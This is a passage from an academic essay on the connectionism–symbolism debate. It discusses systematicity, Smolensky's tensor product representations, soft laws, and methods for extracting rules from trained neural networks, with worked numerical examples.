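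The third premise is the weakest. Constituents alone don't guarantee all four sentences, since a symbolic grammar could list "John" as a possible subject but not as a possible object. The explanation also needs a grammar that treats the two positions alike. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite evidence from Pinker that children never go through a stage of treating them differently. This evidence supports the claim that people are systematic, but treating the positions alike is a feature of people's grammar that having symbols with parts doesn't guarantee.

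### Features and parts

Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that a distributed representation doesn't have constituents just because the pattern for a cup includes some activity that stands for having a handle. "Mary" is part of the expression "John loves Mary", but "has a handle" helps to define the concept of a cup, just as "unmarried man" defines "bachelor". The word "bachelor" doesn't contain the words "unmarried man", and a language could have both expressions without either being part of the other.

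They also consider a proposal to replace sentences with sets of features. "John loves Mary" becomes the set {John-as-subject, loves, Mary-as-object}. This works until the network has to represent "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally". The combined set has features for two subjects, two verbs and two objects, so it also fits "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". A designer could add more specific features, such as "John as a lover of Mary", but would soon need about as many features as there are sentences. They quote George Miller's estimate that there are about as many twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

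Alan Prince and Steven Pinker, in a commentary printed with Smolensky's article, attacked the link he had drawn between small features and inexact rules. Linguists had long described speech sounds with features much finer than words, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate, and had written ordinary symbolic rules about them. A theory can therefore go below the level of everyday concepts and still consist of rules. Smolensky agreed that the size of the features and the exactness of the rules are independent, and said he had deliberately left theories of this kind out of his comparison. His conclusion is therefore narrower than it first appears.

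Prince and Pinker also argued that subsymbols do a poor job without symbols to organise them. Their example was a network by Rumelhart and McClelland that learned the past tenses of English verbs. It represented a word as an unordered set of features, so each feature had to describe three neighbouring sounds to keep track of their order. In this representation, "slit" and "silt" have no more in common than "bird" and "clam". Two words in the Australian language Oykangand, *albal* and *albalbal*, would be represented identically, because the network encoded whether a feature was present but not how often. The network also could not give "ring" and "wring" different past tenses, because they sound the same.

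Smolensky answered that these were faults of one early model, and that networks had since become able to learn their own subsymbols. This is a fair reply to the claim that networks can't do the job. He also pointed to his own general technique for representing lists and trees, which can keep the parts of a sentence in order.

Smolensky had used the coffee example to show that a concept's pattern changes with its context. Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, denied that anything so changeable is a real constituent. On their definition, a constituent must itself occur whenever the whole expression occurs, as the word "Mary" does in every copy of "John loves Mary". They also argued that loosely related patterns would not explain systematicity, because a network with one pattern for John as a lover and a merely similar one for John as a beloved could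 have the first without the second.

However, Fodor and Pylyshyn require only that a word make "approximately the same semantic contribution" from one sentence to the next. It isn't obvious that a family of closely similar patterns fails to meet that requirement.

### Tensor products

Smolensky's technique builds sentences and other structures out of patterns of activity. He circulated it in 1987 and published it in 1990 as *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*. The technique gives a pattern to each role in a sentence and to each filler, a word or phrase that can fill a role. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every number in the filler's pattern by every number in the role's pattern and uses one unit for each product. This operation is the tensor product, written ⊗. The network then adds the results for all the roles on the same units.

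Take just the two people in "John loves the girl". If A is the pattern for John, B the pattern for the girl, r1 the role of lover and r2 the role of beloved, the whole pattern is

S = A⊗r1 + B⊗r2

For example, let A = (2, 1), B = (1, 3), r1 = (1, 0) and r2 = (0.6, 0.8). Each filler and each role has two numbers, so there are four products and four units.

| Pattern | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
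|---|---|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| the girl as beloved | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| John loves the girl (S) | 2.6 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| the girl loves John | 2.2 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 0.8 |

The bottom row uses the same four patterns with the fillers swapped. A network that can build one of these thoughts has everything it needs to build the other.

To find out who the lover is, another set of units can take a weighted sum of units 1 and 2, and the same weighted sum of units 3 and 4. The obvious weights are those of the role itself, r1 = (1, 0). They give (2.6, 2.8), which is A + 0.6B, or John with some of the girl mixed in. The 0.6 is the overlap between the two roles, 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8.

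The weights (1, −0.75) recover John. For the first pair of units the sum is 2.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 2, and for the second it is 2.8 − 0.75 × 2.4 = 1, which gives John's vector, (2, 1). The weights give 1 when applied to r1 and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 when applied to r2, so they keep John and remove the girl. Similarly, the weights (0, 1.25) recover the girl and remove John. Both people can be recovered exactly even though the roles overlap.

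The method stops working when the verb gets its own role, r3, with a filler C, but role patterns still have only two numbers. To read out A, the weights must give 1 on r1 and 0 on r2 and r3, so they must be at right angles to both r2 and r3. In two dimensions, this is possible only if r2 and r3 lie along the same line. But then any weights that cancel r3 also cancel r2, so B cannot be read out without C.

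With r3 = (0, 1), for instance, the weights that recovered John now give A − 0.75C, and those that recovered the girl give B + 1.25C. Exact recovery by weighted sums requires each role pattern to have at least as many numbers as there are roles, and no role pattern can be a weighted sum of the others. The same problem occurs when a network has more features than dimensions. The proof assumes that fillers are recovered by weighted sums and can be any pattern. If the fillers came from a short list, another method could sometimes identify which combination had produced the total.

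A network can also represent sentences inside sentences, but each further level multiplies the number of units it needs. With 100 numbers for each filler and two for each role, one level needs 200 units and ten levels need 102,400. This is relevant to Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint that giving a network more memory means building a different network, whereas a tape machine only needs more tape.

### Exact parts and inexact processing

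If John can be read out exactly from the pattern, then the pattern represents him exactly, but the network may not follow an exact rule when it uses the pattern.

Suppose a second layer of four units has to swap the lover and the beloved. If x and y are the activations of units 1 and 2, its first two units compute 0.6x + 0.8y and 0.8x − 0.6y, and its other two do the same with units 3 and 4. Given "John loves the girl", the layer produces 2.2, 1.6, 3.6 and 0.8, which is exactly the encoding of "the girl loves John". The same weights work for any two fillers, including ones the network has never combined before. The network therefore follows an exact rule for swapping lover and beloved without ever reading out who they are.

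Suppose that units in the second layer cannot go above 2, as real network units often have a ceiling. The layer then produces 2, 1.6, 2 and 0.8. The input is as exact as before, but the weights for the lover are now (0.8, 1.4) instead of the girl's pattern, (1, 3). They are closer to John's pattern, so a reader who picked the nearest known person would conclude that John still loves someone. For fillers with smaller numbers, the ceiling would have no effect and the rule would hold. Exact constituents can therefore coexist with rules that are right only within limits, and Smolensky wanted that combination. In his reply to one commentator, he said that such representations could get "close enough to do the necessary work".

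This did not satisfy Fodor and McLaughlin, because by their definition John is not a constituent of the pattern S. Its activations are 2.6, 0.8, 2.8 and 2.4, and John's own numbers, 2 and 1, are not among them, although an observer can calculate them. Fodor and McLaughlin also argued that it isn't enough for a systematic network to be possible. They considered the systematicity of thought a law, so a theory has to explain why minds must have it. Nothing about networks in general requires weights that treat lovers and beloveds alike.

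One reply to the first objection is that the exchanging network responds correctly to who is in which role, which is the point of having constituents. The network is an awkward case for the dilemma because it follows the classical rule perfectly without containing the parts named in the rule. The second objection is stronger, but it also applies to symbol systems, since someone can write a lopsided grammar.

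The dispute did not end in agreement. In *On being systematically connectionist*, Niklasson and van Gelder wrote that they knew of no major supporter of the classical view who had conceded in print that a network explained systematicity without classical symbols. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997), Fodor rejected a later version of Smolensky's proposal, in which patterns of activity encode the tree structures that linguists draw for sentences. McLaughlin was still defending the challenge in *Systematicity redux* (2009), against critics who believed that human thought isn't systematic.

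Phillips and Halford compared networks with people and found that, in simulations, two widely used kinds of network generalised less systematically than human subjects did. Tensor networks overcame this limitation. This suggests that some kind of structure has to be built in or learned, but it does not settle whether that structure must be classical.

### Laws with exceptions that no list completes

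Horgan and Tienson accept the classical claims that people think in structured symbols, a language of thought, and that mental processes respond to the structure of those symbols. But they deny that exact rules govern these processes. Aizawa (1994), in *Representations without Rules, Connectionism and the Syntactic Argument*, explains their view in detail in order to refute it.

One of Aizawa's examples is the generalisation that a person who wants a beer and believes there is one in the refrigerator will go to the refrigerator. It fails if the person has a stroke on the way or a falling aeroplane hits the house. These exceptions come from outside psychology, and everyone in the debate accepts that psychological laws have them. The generalisation also has psychological exceptions. It fails if the person doesn't want to miss the conversation, is on a diet, or believes that someone has wired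 the refrigerator to a bomb.

The traditional hope is that psychologists can build all the psychological exceptions into the law, so that it fails only when something like a stroke interferes. Horgan and Tienson would call such a law quasi-exceptionless. They think the true laws are soft, which means that some psychological exceptions will always remain. Soft laws are different from laws of chance, because a law that gives a person exactly a 30% chance of getting up is quasi-exceptionless if the 30% holds in every case it covers.

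Horgan and Tienson's main example is a professional basketball player deciding whether to shoot or pass. The choice may depend on the player's own speed and recent shooting, the positions and skills of four teammates and five opponents, where the referees are, the time left, and the mood of the game. They believe that nobody could complete this list even in principle, and that most human decisions are like this. The example makes their claim plausible, but they are extrapolating from it. A very long list can still be finite, and anyone who expects psychology to keep improving can extrapolate to the opposite conclusion.

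They hoped that networks would show how a mind could work like this. In 1988 they conceded that no existing network did so, because none had properly structured symbols. They looked to Smolensky's tensor products to supply such symbols. By 1992 they described it as an open question whether a network could combine structured symbols with soft laws.

### The syntactic argument

Horgan and Tienson themselves raised an obvious difficulty, which they called the syntactic argument. The units of a network follow exact rules. If the network represents anything, rules must also specify which patterns of activity represent what. Together, these two sets of rules seem to imply exact rules about the representations. Dietrich and Fields had made much the same objection to Smolensky.

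Aizawa develops the argument with a network of two input units and two output units, each either on or off. There are four possible inputs and four possible outputs, so the network must compute one of 4⁴ = 256 functions. The network in the table switches on both outputs unless both inputs are off. Each output unit means "flee". The last two columns give two interpretations of the inputs.

| Input | Output | First interpretation | Second interpretation |
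|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 0 (stay) | no dog | no dog |
| 0 1 | 1 1 (flee) | dog on the right | no dog |
| 1 0 | 1 1 (flee) | dog on the left | dog |
| 1 1 | 1 1 (flee) | dogs on both sides | dog |

Under the first interpretation, the network follows rules such as "if there is a dog on the right, flee". A stroke could make the network break these rules, but no further belief or desire could, so the rules are quasi-exceptionless. Aizawa extends the construction to networks with more units, chance behaviour and hidden layers.

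The second interpretation tests a reply by Horgan and Tienson, who point out that several patterns of activity can represent the same thing. Here two patterns represent "no dog", one leading to flight and the other not. Aizawa combines them into the rule "if there is no dog, flee or don't flee", which again has no exceptions. The argument technically survives, but the rule covers every possible output and so can't fail. A psychologist couldn't use it to predict behaviour, and Horgan and Tienson could reasonably say that such a rule is what they meant by a soft law.

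In their other example, a network learns to go into state C when given A and into an incompatible state, D, when given B. Horgan and Tienson say that these two generalisations don't settle what the network will do when given A and B together. Two such networks that started training with different random weights could obey both generalisations and still behave differently when given both inputs. Aizawa replies that there is a fact about what each particular network will do, and that we can find it with the syntactic argument. Aizawa is right, but psychologists look for laws that hold across people. If people with the same beliefs and desires each need a different table, there may be exact rules for each person but none that hold for people in general.

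Horgan and Tienson's remaining defence is that rules have to be tractable. They wrote that a list of every possible input with its output would not count as a set of rules. Aizawa answers that programmers write such lists all the time, for example with Pascal's CASE statement, and that textbooks on computability require only that a program be finite. The usual mathematical test of tractability doesn't help them either, because it measures how fast the work grows as inputs get longer, and a given network takes inputs of only one length.

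He adds that even if the lists are intractable, the laws that govern networks would be intractable but exact, and so not soft. He also denies that his argument turns a chess player's mind into one giant table that matches positions to moves. On his account, each step from one representation to the next has its own table, and Horgan and Tienson are free to say what those steps are.

Aizawa is right that exact rules must exist, at least for networks of on-off units whose patterns have fixed meanings, because such a network can always be described exactly in terms of its representations. Smolensky avoids this conclusion only by denying that patterns have fixed meanings. But an exact description can be too long for anyone to read. For a layer of just 50 on-off units with a different meaning for each pattern, it would be a table with 2⁵⁰ lines, about a million billion.

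Aizawa anticipates the objection that such a table describes a network without governing it. He challenges his opponents to find a sense of "govern" that excludes his rules but includes soft laws. That challenge is hard for Horgan and Tienson to meet, but it doesn't affect someone who thinks that only the weights and activations govern the network, and that tables and soft laws both describe the result.

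### Whether approximate symbols name anything

If only the account in terms of units is exact, the concepts in the approximate account might not refer to anything real. In *From connectionism to eliminativism*, Stich draws this conclusion on the assumption that Smolensky's programme succeeds. He compares these concepts to caloric, the fluid that Lavoisier thought caused heat. The caloric theory was serious science, and its predictions improved over many years. But when the kinetic theory explained heat as the motion of molecules and made better predictions, scientists concluded that caloric doesn't exist.

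Stich recognises that a false theory can still be about real things. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but nobody thinks Copernicus showed that planets don't exist. Stich knows of no agreed test for telling false theories about real things from theories about things that don't exist. He suggests asking whether the new theory contains anything that the old theory's terms could refer to, and says the answer is bound to be a judgement call.

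Stich thinks that mental symbols generally have no identifiable counterparts in a neural network. In a symbolic program, ceasing to believe that the hippie touched the debutante means adding a "not" to a stored expression, and learning what an echidna is means adding a new symbol. When a network learns either of these things, weights change throughout it. Stich expects that there will generally be no identifiable group of elements that represented the hippie's act both before and after the change, or that now refers to echidnas.

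Smolensky thought this was a strange lesson to draw from the history of heat. The caloric theory was abandoned, but the large-scale science of heat survived as thermodynamics, and he regarded the kinetic theory as the classic case of a lower-level theory that vindicated and refined a higher-level one. He conceded that symbols would probably turn out to be less solid than the traditional view supposed. He thought this was normal when a lower-level theory explains a higher-level one, because what had seemed a hard, stable substance turns out to be something more abstract that emerges from the interaction of smaller things.

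Stich and Smolensky are partly addressing different questions, since Stich is concerned with the fluid and Smolensky with the laws. Stich's own account supports both, because he mentions that Carnot arrived at the second law of thermodynamics while still thinking of heat as flowing caloric. Physicists kept the law after they abandoned caloric. Rules of thought could likewise remain good approximations even if nothing in the brain matches their symbols.

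Whether anything matches them depends on the network. In the tensor product example, John has a definite pattern, and fixed weights recover it from any sentence with the same two roles, so the symbol "John" can name that pattern. But Smolensky's method supplies the pattern by design. Stich made a prediction about networks that nobody had designed this way, and in 1988 neither he nor Smolensky had examined the insides of enough trained networks to know whether it was true.

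## The view that rules can be extracted from distributed networks

By 1995 several groups had found ways to extract rules from trained networks. Four projects make the best case that this can be done, and they differ mainly in how much the researchers arranged beforehand. In one, the researchers built their networks from rules, while in another they used ordinary networks and didn't try to interpret the hidden units.

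### Networks that start out as rules

*Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) begins with rules written by experts, which may be incomplete or partly wrong. A program called KBANN turns these rules into a network. Each condition and each conclusion becomes a unit, and a connection with a large weight links each condition to the conclusion it supports. KBANN also adds many connections with small weights, so that training can bring in conditions the experts left out. Backpropagation then adjusts the weights to fit a set of examples, and another program extracts the corrected rules from the network.

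The hidden units in such a network have names from the start. If a unit stood for condition B before training, Towell and Shavlik label the rule they extract from it as a rule about B. This works only if training leaves the unit's meaning mostly unchanged. They found that meanings were usually quite stable in their trained networks, though they cite earlier work suggesting that this may not be true in general. They also assume that every unit ends up almost fully on or almost fully off, which a steeper activation function can guarantee.

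With these two assumptions, extraction becomes arithmetic on one unit at a time. Suppose unit A receives a weight of 1 from each of B, C and D and a weight of −1 from E, and comes on when its total input exceeds 1.5. The older "subset" method looks for combinations of inputs that are enough to switch A on whatever the other inputs do. It finds four rules:

- if B, C and D, then A
- if B, C and not E, then A
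- if B, D and not E, then A
- if C, D and not E, then A

The number of combinations to check doubles with every added connection, so programs have to cut the search short. Even so, the subset method produced about 300 rules for each of two molecular biology problems. The four rules above also obscure the simple pattern that A comes on when at least three of "B", "C", "D" and "not E" hold.

Towell and Shavlik therefore developed a method that searches for n-of-m rules directly. Suppose a unit has a threshold of 5 and five incoming weights of 3.1, 3.0, 2.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The method merges similar weights into groups until no two groups are within 0.25 of each other, then replaces each weight with its group's average. This gives three weights of 3.0 and two of 0.15. The method drops the two small weights because they add at most 0.3, which can never change whether the total passes 5. This leaves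 the rule "at least two of the first three inputs are active".

With a threshold of 5, this rule matches the original unit on all 32 combinations of inputs. With a threshold of 5.95, the rule would be wrong on one. The second and third inputs alone send 5.9, so the original unit stays off, but the rule switches it on. The method retrains the thresholds to correct such errors, but no threshold would help here, because averaging makes any two of the three large inputs send the same total.

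The finished rules describe the simplified network exactly but only approximate the trained network. Towell and Shavlik accept that extracted rules can err in both directions, mostly because of the combined effect of lightly weighted connections that the rules leave out. They say the only sure way to avoid such errors is to copy out every unit and connection.

On new examples from the two biological problems, the extracted rules were nearly as accurate as the networks and more accurate than the rules from the subset method. They were also at least as accurate as the rules from programs that had revised the experts' rules directly, without a network. This last comparison is the most impressive because it suggests that the networks learned corrections that purely symbolic methods missed, and that the extracted rules preserved them.

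The project shows that symbolic knowledge can be inserted into a network, improved by training and extracted in readable form. It doesn't show how to name a unit whose meaning comes entirely from training, because the experts' rules had supplied the names and training hardly changed what the units meant.

### Proving rules about a network as a whole

In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun avoids having to name hidden units by leaving them out of the rules. The rules have the form "if each input lies within a certain range, the network's answer is class C". Thrun uses validity interval analysis to try to prove that such a rule holds for every input it covers.

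A validity interval is a range that a unit's activation must lie in. If nothing is known about a unit, its interval is the full range from 0 to 1. Take a single unit with inputs x1, x2 and x3, weights 4, 1 and −3, and a bias of −2, so that

net input = 4x1 + x2 − 3x3 − 2

The unit applies the sigmoid curve to this number, and we count any output above 0.5 as a "yes". To prove the rule that the answer is "yes" whenever x1 = 1 and x3 = 0, the method assumes the opposite, an output of 0.5 or less, which requires a net input of 0 or less. But with x1 = 1 and x3 = 0, the net input is 2 + x2, which lies between 2 and 3 because x2 lies between 0 and 1. The output is therefore between 0.88 and 0.95. This contradicts the assumption, so the rule is correct and needs no condition on x2.

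In a network with hidden layers, the method works in both directions. The intervals of one layer limit the possible activations of the next, and the assumed output limits the possible activations of the layers before it. At each step, linear programming calculates the tightest limits, and the intervals can only shrink or stay the same. If they contradict each other, no input can break the rule. The method works however distributed the hidden units are, because it doesn't require knowing what they represent.

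Thrun finds rules worth proving by starting from a single input and widening its ranges a little at a time for as long as the proof succeeds. In the example, with x1 fixed at 1, the range for x3 could extend from 0 to any value below two-thirds.

The main experiment used a robot arm with five joints, mounted on a table. Thrun trained a network on 8,192 examples to calculate the position of the arm's tip from the joint angles. A set of angles counts as safe if the tip stays above the table. Starting from one safe position, the method proved that the network gives a safe answer whenever the second joint is at 90.5° or less and the third is at 27.3° or less, whatever the angles of the other three. This rule alone covers 17.1% of all possible positions, and an engineer could easily remember it.

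Covering the remaining positions took far more rules, as the averages show.

| Number of rules | Share of positions covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

The single unit shows why the returns diminish. With x2 at 0, the boundary between "yes" and "no" is the line 4x1 − 3x3 = 2, which slants across the square of possible values. A rule that gives one range for x1 and another for x3 covers a rectangle, and no finite number of upright rectangles can exactly fill the area beside a slanted line. The rule "if 4x1 + x2 − 3x3 is greater than 2" would cover everything, but it only repeats the unit's weights and bias. The robot network's boundary is curved, and Thrun says no finite number of rules will ever completely cover its input space.

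*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) defines a rule about a network N as a statement of the form φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)), where φ is a condition on the input and ψ a condition on the output. An ideal set of such rules is always correct and covers every input. The robot rules are correct but leave many inputs uncovered. The n-of-m rules from molecular biology cover every input, but their output sometimes differs from the network's.

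The proofs also concern only the network, so if the network incorrectly predicts where the tip of the arm will be, following a proven rule could still drive the arm into the table. A failed proof doesn't show that a rule is wrong. The method analyses each layer of weights separately, which makes its limits looser than necessary, so it can miss correct rules.

Thrun doubted that anyone would ever find a way to turn arbitrary networks into rules that are both accurate and compact, and wrote that "Neural networks are their own best description". This is close to Smolensky's claim that precise descriptions in everyday concepts are generally not tractable. Thrun's doubt is somewhat more credible because his own extraction method worked.

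### A network that researchers pushed towards rules

Smolensky himself helped build a network that learns rules. *Rule Induction through Integrated Symbolic and Subsymbolic Processing*, by McMillan, Mozer and Smolensky, describes RuleNet, a 1991 system that learns to turn one string of four symbols into another. For example, when the first symbol belongs to category W and the third to category Y, a rule might swap the first two symbols, replace the third with "a" and leave the fourth unchanged, so that "abcd" becomes "baad". RuleNet receives only pairs of input and output strings, so it has to learn both the categories and the rules.

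RuleNet has one condition unit for each rule. These units compete, and the winner switches on a set of weights that carries out the rule's action. The researchers know in advance which patterns of weights would encode a rule exactly, and they call these patterns weight templates. For a condition that requires two categories, a template might have two weights of 4, zeros everywhere else and a bias of −6. If only one category is present, the total is −2 and the unit stays off, but if both are present, the total is 2 and it comes on. With a bias of −2 instead, the unit comes on when either category is present.

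Training keeps the weights close to such templates. From time to time, the researchers replace the learned weights with the nearest template, read off the rules, add room for one more rule and continue training. *The Connectionist Scientist Game* compares this cycle to the way scientists form, test and refine hypotheses. In one run with 200 examples, RuleNet had two rules covering 24.5% of the examples after 8,000 passes through them, three rules covering 52% after 12,000 passes, and five rules covering all of them after 20,000. Those five were the rules that had generated the examples, apart from the names of the categories.

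McMillan and colleagues tried 14 training sets, with at least five runs on each. When RuleNet reached a complete set of rules, that set was nearly always the original one, and otherwise equivalent to it. On four of the training sets, they also compared RuleNet with a standard network and with a network that had essentially the same structure as RuleNet but no templates. All three learned the training examples perfectly. The table shows how they did on new strings.

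| Training examples | Test examples | RuleNet | Same structure, no templates | Standard network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1,635 | 100% | 22% | 27% |
| 45 | 1,380 | 100% | 7% | 7% |
| 45 | 1,380 | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| 75 | 1,995 | 100% | 27% | 35% |

The comparison with the network without templates shows that the benefit came from the rules, not from the arrangement of the units. But the rules fit RuleNet so well because the researchers repeatedly changed it to match them. The standard network also learned every training example, but its results on new strings show that it had not learned these rules. A faithful extraction from it would have produced a different result, probably a much messier one.

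Smolensky's part in the project is consistent with his theory, since he had never denied that networks can follow rules. The paper describes learning rules as "intrinsically a symbolic process" but learning categories as "intrinsically subsymbolic", because real categories such as "liberals" and "conservatives" have a complicated statistical structure that combinations of "and", "or" and "not" can seldom capture. On this view, a rule can be exact as long as we take its categories for granted, but the categories themselves are hard to define.

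The string experiments avoid that trouble because each category is a short list of letters. They were meant as a simplified version of tasks such as forming the past tense of verbs, without exceptions like irregular verbs. McMillan and colleagues also gave RuleNet a task closer to real language, in which it had to decide what role each noun plays in a sentence. In "The boy ate the pasta with the fork", the fork is an instrument, whereas in "The boy ate the pasta with cheese", the cheese is part of what was eaten.

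From 152 sentences, RuleNet learned five categories and six rules. One rule labels the noun after "with" as an instrument if it is a utensil and the object of the verb is a thing. The rules covered 97% of the training sentences and were correct for 84% of 1,307 new ones. RuleNet's rules were only approximate here, where the sentences had not been generated from rules of this kind.

### A network trained on logic problems

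Mozer and Smolensky wrote in 1989 that anyone who opens up a network sees only "a big pile of goo". But Berkeley, Dawson, Medler and colleagues (1995), in *Density Plots of Hidden Value Unit Activations Reveal Interpretable Bands*, found interpretable bands in the activations of hidden units. They trained a network to identify the type and validity of 576 short arguments, such as "If A then B; A; therefore B", without starting from rules or pushing the weights towards templates. The network had 14 input units, ten hidden units and three output units.

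The network was unusual in using value units, whose activity follows a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve instead of the sigmoid. Each unit is therefore most active at one particular total input and less active above or below it.

After training, the researchers ran all 576 problems through the network again and recorded the activation of every hidden unit. The values tended to fall into bands separated by gaps. The researchers then looked for features shared by all the problems in a band, either an input that always had the same value or two inputs that were always equal or always opposite. They found such features for almost every band. Berkeley's *What the #$\*%! is a Subsymbol?* gives the results for hidden unit 8, which are the clearest.

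| Band | Average activation | Number of problems | What the problems share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 | 192 | "or" |
| B | 0.11 | 192 | "if … then" |
| C | 0.82 | 192 | "not both … and" |

The bands also fitted together into something like rules of inference. Modus ponens is the form of argument in the example above, where the second sentence states the "if" part of the first and the conclusion states the "then" part. Every valid modus ponens problem produced the same pattern of bands across all ten hidden units. When the researchers put together what those bands stood for, they got four conditions:

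- the connective is "if … then"
- the letter after "if" is the letter in the second sentence
- the letter after "then" is the letter in the conclusion
- the letter after "if" and the second sentence are either both negated or both not negated

The textbook rule has all four conditions and a fifth, that the letter after "then" and the conclusion must be both negated or both not negated. The network never learned this fifth condition because the training problems didn't require it. If the four conditions describe how the network works, it should accept "If A then B; A; therefore not B" as valid.

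This is the best example of extraction's usefulness in any of the four projects. A perfect score on the 576 problems would not reveal the missing condition, but the extracted rule does, and researchers can use it to work out which new problem to try. *PDP networks can provide models that are not mere implementations* (1997) argues that a network's internal workings can look very classical and still provide a theory of their own. The missing condition gives this some support, since a network that merely implemented the textbook rule would have included it.

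Berkeley goes further, arguing that if a symbol is any pattern that can stand for something, then the activations of hidden unit 8 are symbols, and the difference between symbols and subsymbols may be smaller than people had supposed. However, most hidden units were harder to label than unit 8. In unit 3, for example, 456 of the 576 problems fell into a band near zero and had nothing definite in common. The method also identifies what the problems in a band have in common without checking whether problems outside the band have it too.

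### Whether the bands do what their labels suggest

A label for a band is a guess about the network's inner process, and removing the unit is one way to test it. Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005) did this in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, using the same logic problems and a network of nine hidden value units. One unit appeared to detect "not both … and". When they removed it, the network got all 192 problems with that connective wrong and made no other mistakes, which is strong evidence for the label.

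Another unit appeared to respond to both "if … then" and "not both … and". Removing it ruined the network's performance on all 192 "if … then" problems but on none of the others. The label was therefore a poor guide to the unit's role in the network.

The bell-shaped units may be a special case, since Dawson and Medler (1996), in *Of Mushrooms and Machine Learning*, report that clear bands were not typical of ordinary networks with sigmoid units. In the same experiment, Medler and colleagues also trained a sigmoid network on the logic problems, and they could still interpret some of its units. One seemed to detect "if … then" and "or", and removing it caused no errors on the "not both" problems. But no unit's removal caused errors on only one connective, and removing a unit caused 194 errors on average, compared with 121 in the network of value units. Knowledge was more spread out in the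 sigmoid network, so a rule for any one unit would explain less of what the network did.

Readable bands don't always produce short rules, either. Dawson and Medler trained a network with four hidden units to sort 8,124 descriptions of mushrooms into edible and inedible, which it did without a mistake. Four patterns of bands account for all 4,208 edible ones, and one of these patterns, in which the units detect no sign of poison, accounts for 4,064. The rules for edible mushrooms are therefore short when stated in terms of bands, but most of the complexity has moved into the definitions of the bands. Listing what the mushrooms in one band have in common takes a whole paragraph, with conditions on gills, stalk, veil and rings, and further conditions on spore colour that depend on the smell.

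### Inputs that already had names

The four projects show that trained networks are sometimes readable, and that people can prove rules about a network's answers even when its internal representation is distributed. But Smolensky's claim was about intuition, where he thought the units have no everyday meaning. Testing that claim with a network requires units that don't represent everyday concepts at the start, so that the network has to build any such concepts itself.

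In these projects, the researchers mostly supplied the concepts as inputs. The DNA network receives named bases in known positions, RuleNet receives letters or words in labelled places, and the robot network receives joint angles. Much the same is true of the automata that other groups extracted from networks that read strings of symbols. In the logic network, two of the 14 input units encode the connective, with 0 and 1 for "or", 1 and 1 for "if … then", and 1 and 0 for "not both". Hidden unit 8 takes this information, which already has a name, and passes it on in another form. Berkeley points out in *Connectionism Reconsidered* that this was predictable, because no network can solve the problems without taking the connective into account.

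The choice of tasks also favoured rules. Shavlik writes of using networks for "symbol-oriented learning tasks", and McMillan and colleagues recommend first finding "a fundamentally rule-governed domain". Such tasks are sensible for developing a method, because researchers know what a right answer looks like, but they are a biased sample for judging how much of what networks know can be put into rules. Formal logic is an especially easy case, since people invented its rules to be stated and checked in words.

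The robot arm is the hardest of these cases to reconcile with the view that distributed representations rule out exact statements, because the rules were provably correct even though the hidden units had no names. But the rules are readable only because "the angle of the second joint" means something to an engineer. If we applied the same method to a network that recognises cups in photographs, we might prove that the network answers "cup" whenever each of several thousand pixels lies within a certain range of brightness. That rule would be correct for every picture it covers, but no closer to a description in everyday concepts than the weights are.

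Some hidden units in this line of work do resemble subsymbols. Piercey and Dawson (1999), in *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks*, trained a network with six hidden value units to answer 312 questions about six family trees, such as "Who is Victoria's father?" Two of the hidden units keep track of which family the question is about. For this question, the other four fall into bands with the following rough meanings:

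- not an aunt or uncle
- a parent of Victoria
- the husband or wife of a certain person in the first generation, or a parent of a certain person in the second
- male

None of these bands stands for Victoria's father, Christopher, but he is the only person who fits all four. If the question is about her mother instead, only the last unit changes band, and the answer becomes Penelope.

Dawson had worked on the original logic network, and Piercey and Dawson use the family network to argue that Berkeley's conclusion about symbols was premature. They say that such networks pool activations numerically rather than performing symbolic operations on them, even when each band has a clear meaning. This is a good objection to the claim that the network uses rules internally, but a weaker objection to extraction, because "the person who fits all four descriptions" is still a good rule for predicting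 the answer.

The family network is the closest of the networks to the situation Smolensky had in mind, because there is no everyday word for the third band. People can still describe its meaning, but only because the researchers gave each person's sex and generation their own input units.

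## What would count as an exact translation into rules

The program that runs a neural network on an ordinary computer is already an exact description of that network in symbols. Smolensky raised this issue because it seemed to make his dispute with the symbolic tradition pointless. Computers and networks can simulate each other. Some people concluded that networks had nothing new to offer, since a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can already carry out any step-by-step procedure.

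Smolensky answered that the symbols in a simulating program stand for activations and weights, not for everyday concepts. A line of such a program might be "multiply the activation of unit 12 by 0.02 and add the result to the input of unit 40". This counts as a symbolic rule, but it doesn't use the concepts people use to think about physics or English.

If a network is defined by a differential equation, like the ones in Smolensky's hypothesis, a program that simulates it only approximates it, because the program advances time in small steps. The error matters little in practice, since programmers can make the steps smaller. Smolensky's main point was that asking whether the mind is a symbolic program or a network is useless until someone says what the symbols mean.

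### Truth tables and majority votes

Exactness can be easy to achieve even when the rules must use everyday concepts. If a network's inputs are n yes-or-no questions with ordinary names, anyone with enough time can run every combination of answers through it and record the outputs in a truth table. The table has 2ⁿ rows, each of which is an if-then rule in everyday terms. For the network that predicts party membership from 16 votes, that means 65,536 rows. The table matches the network perfectly, but a reader would learn little about Congress from it.

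How far such a table can shrink depends on the language. Take a unit that comes on when at least 11 of its 21 inputs are on. Its truth table has 2²¹ = 2,097,152 rows. Dropping the conditions that make no difference leaves rules that each name 11 inputs and switch the unit on if all of them are on. There are as many of these rules as there are ways to choose 11 inputs from 21:

C(21, 11) = 21! ÷ (11! × 10!) = 352,716

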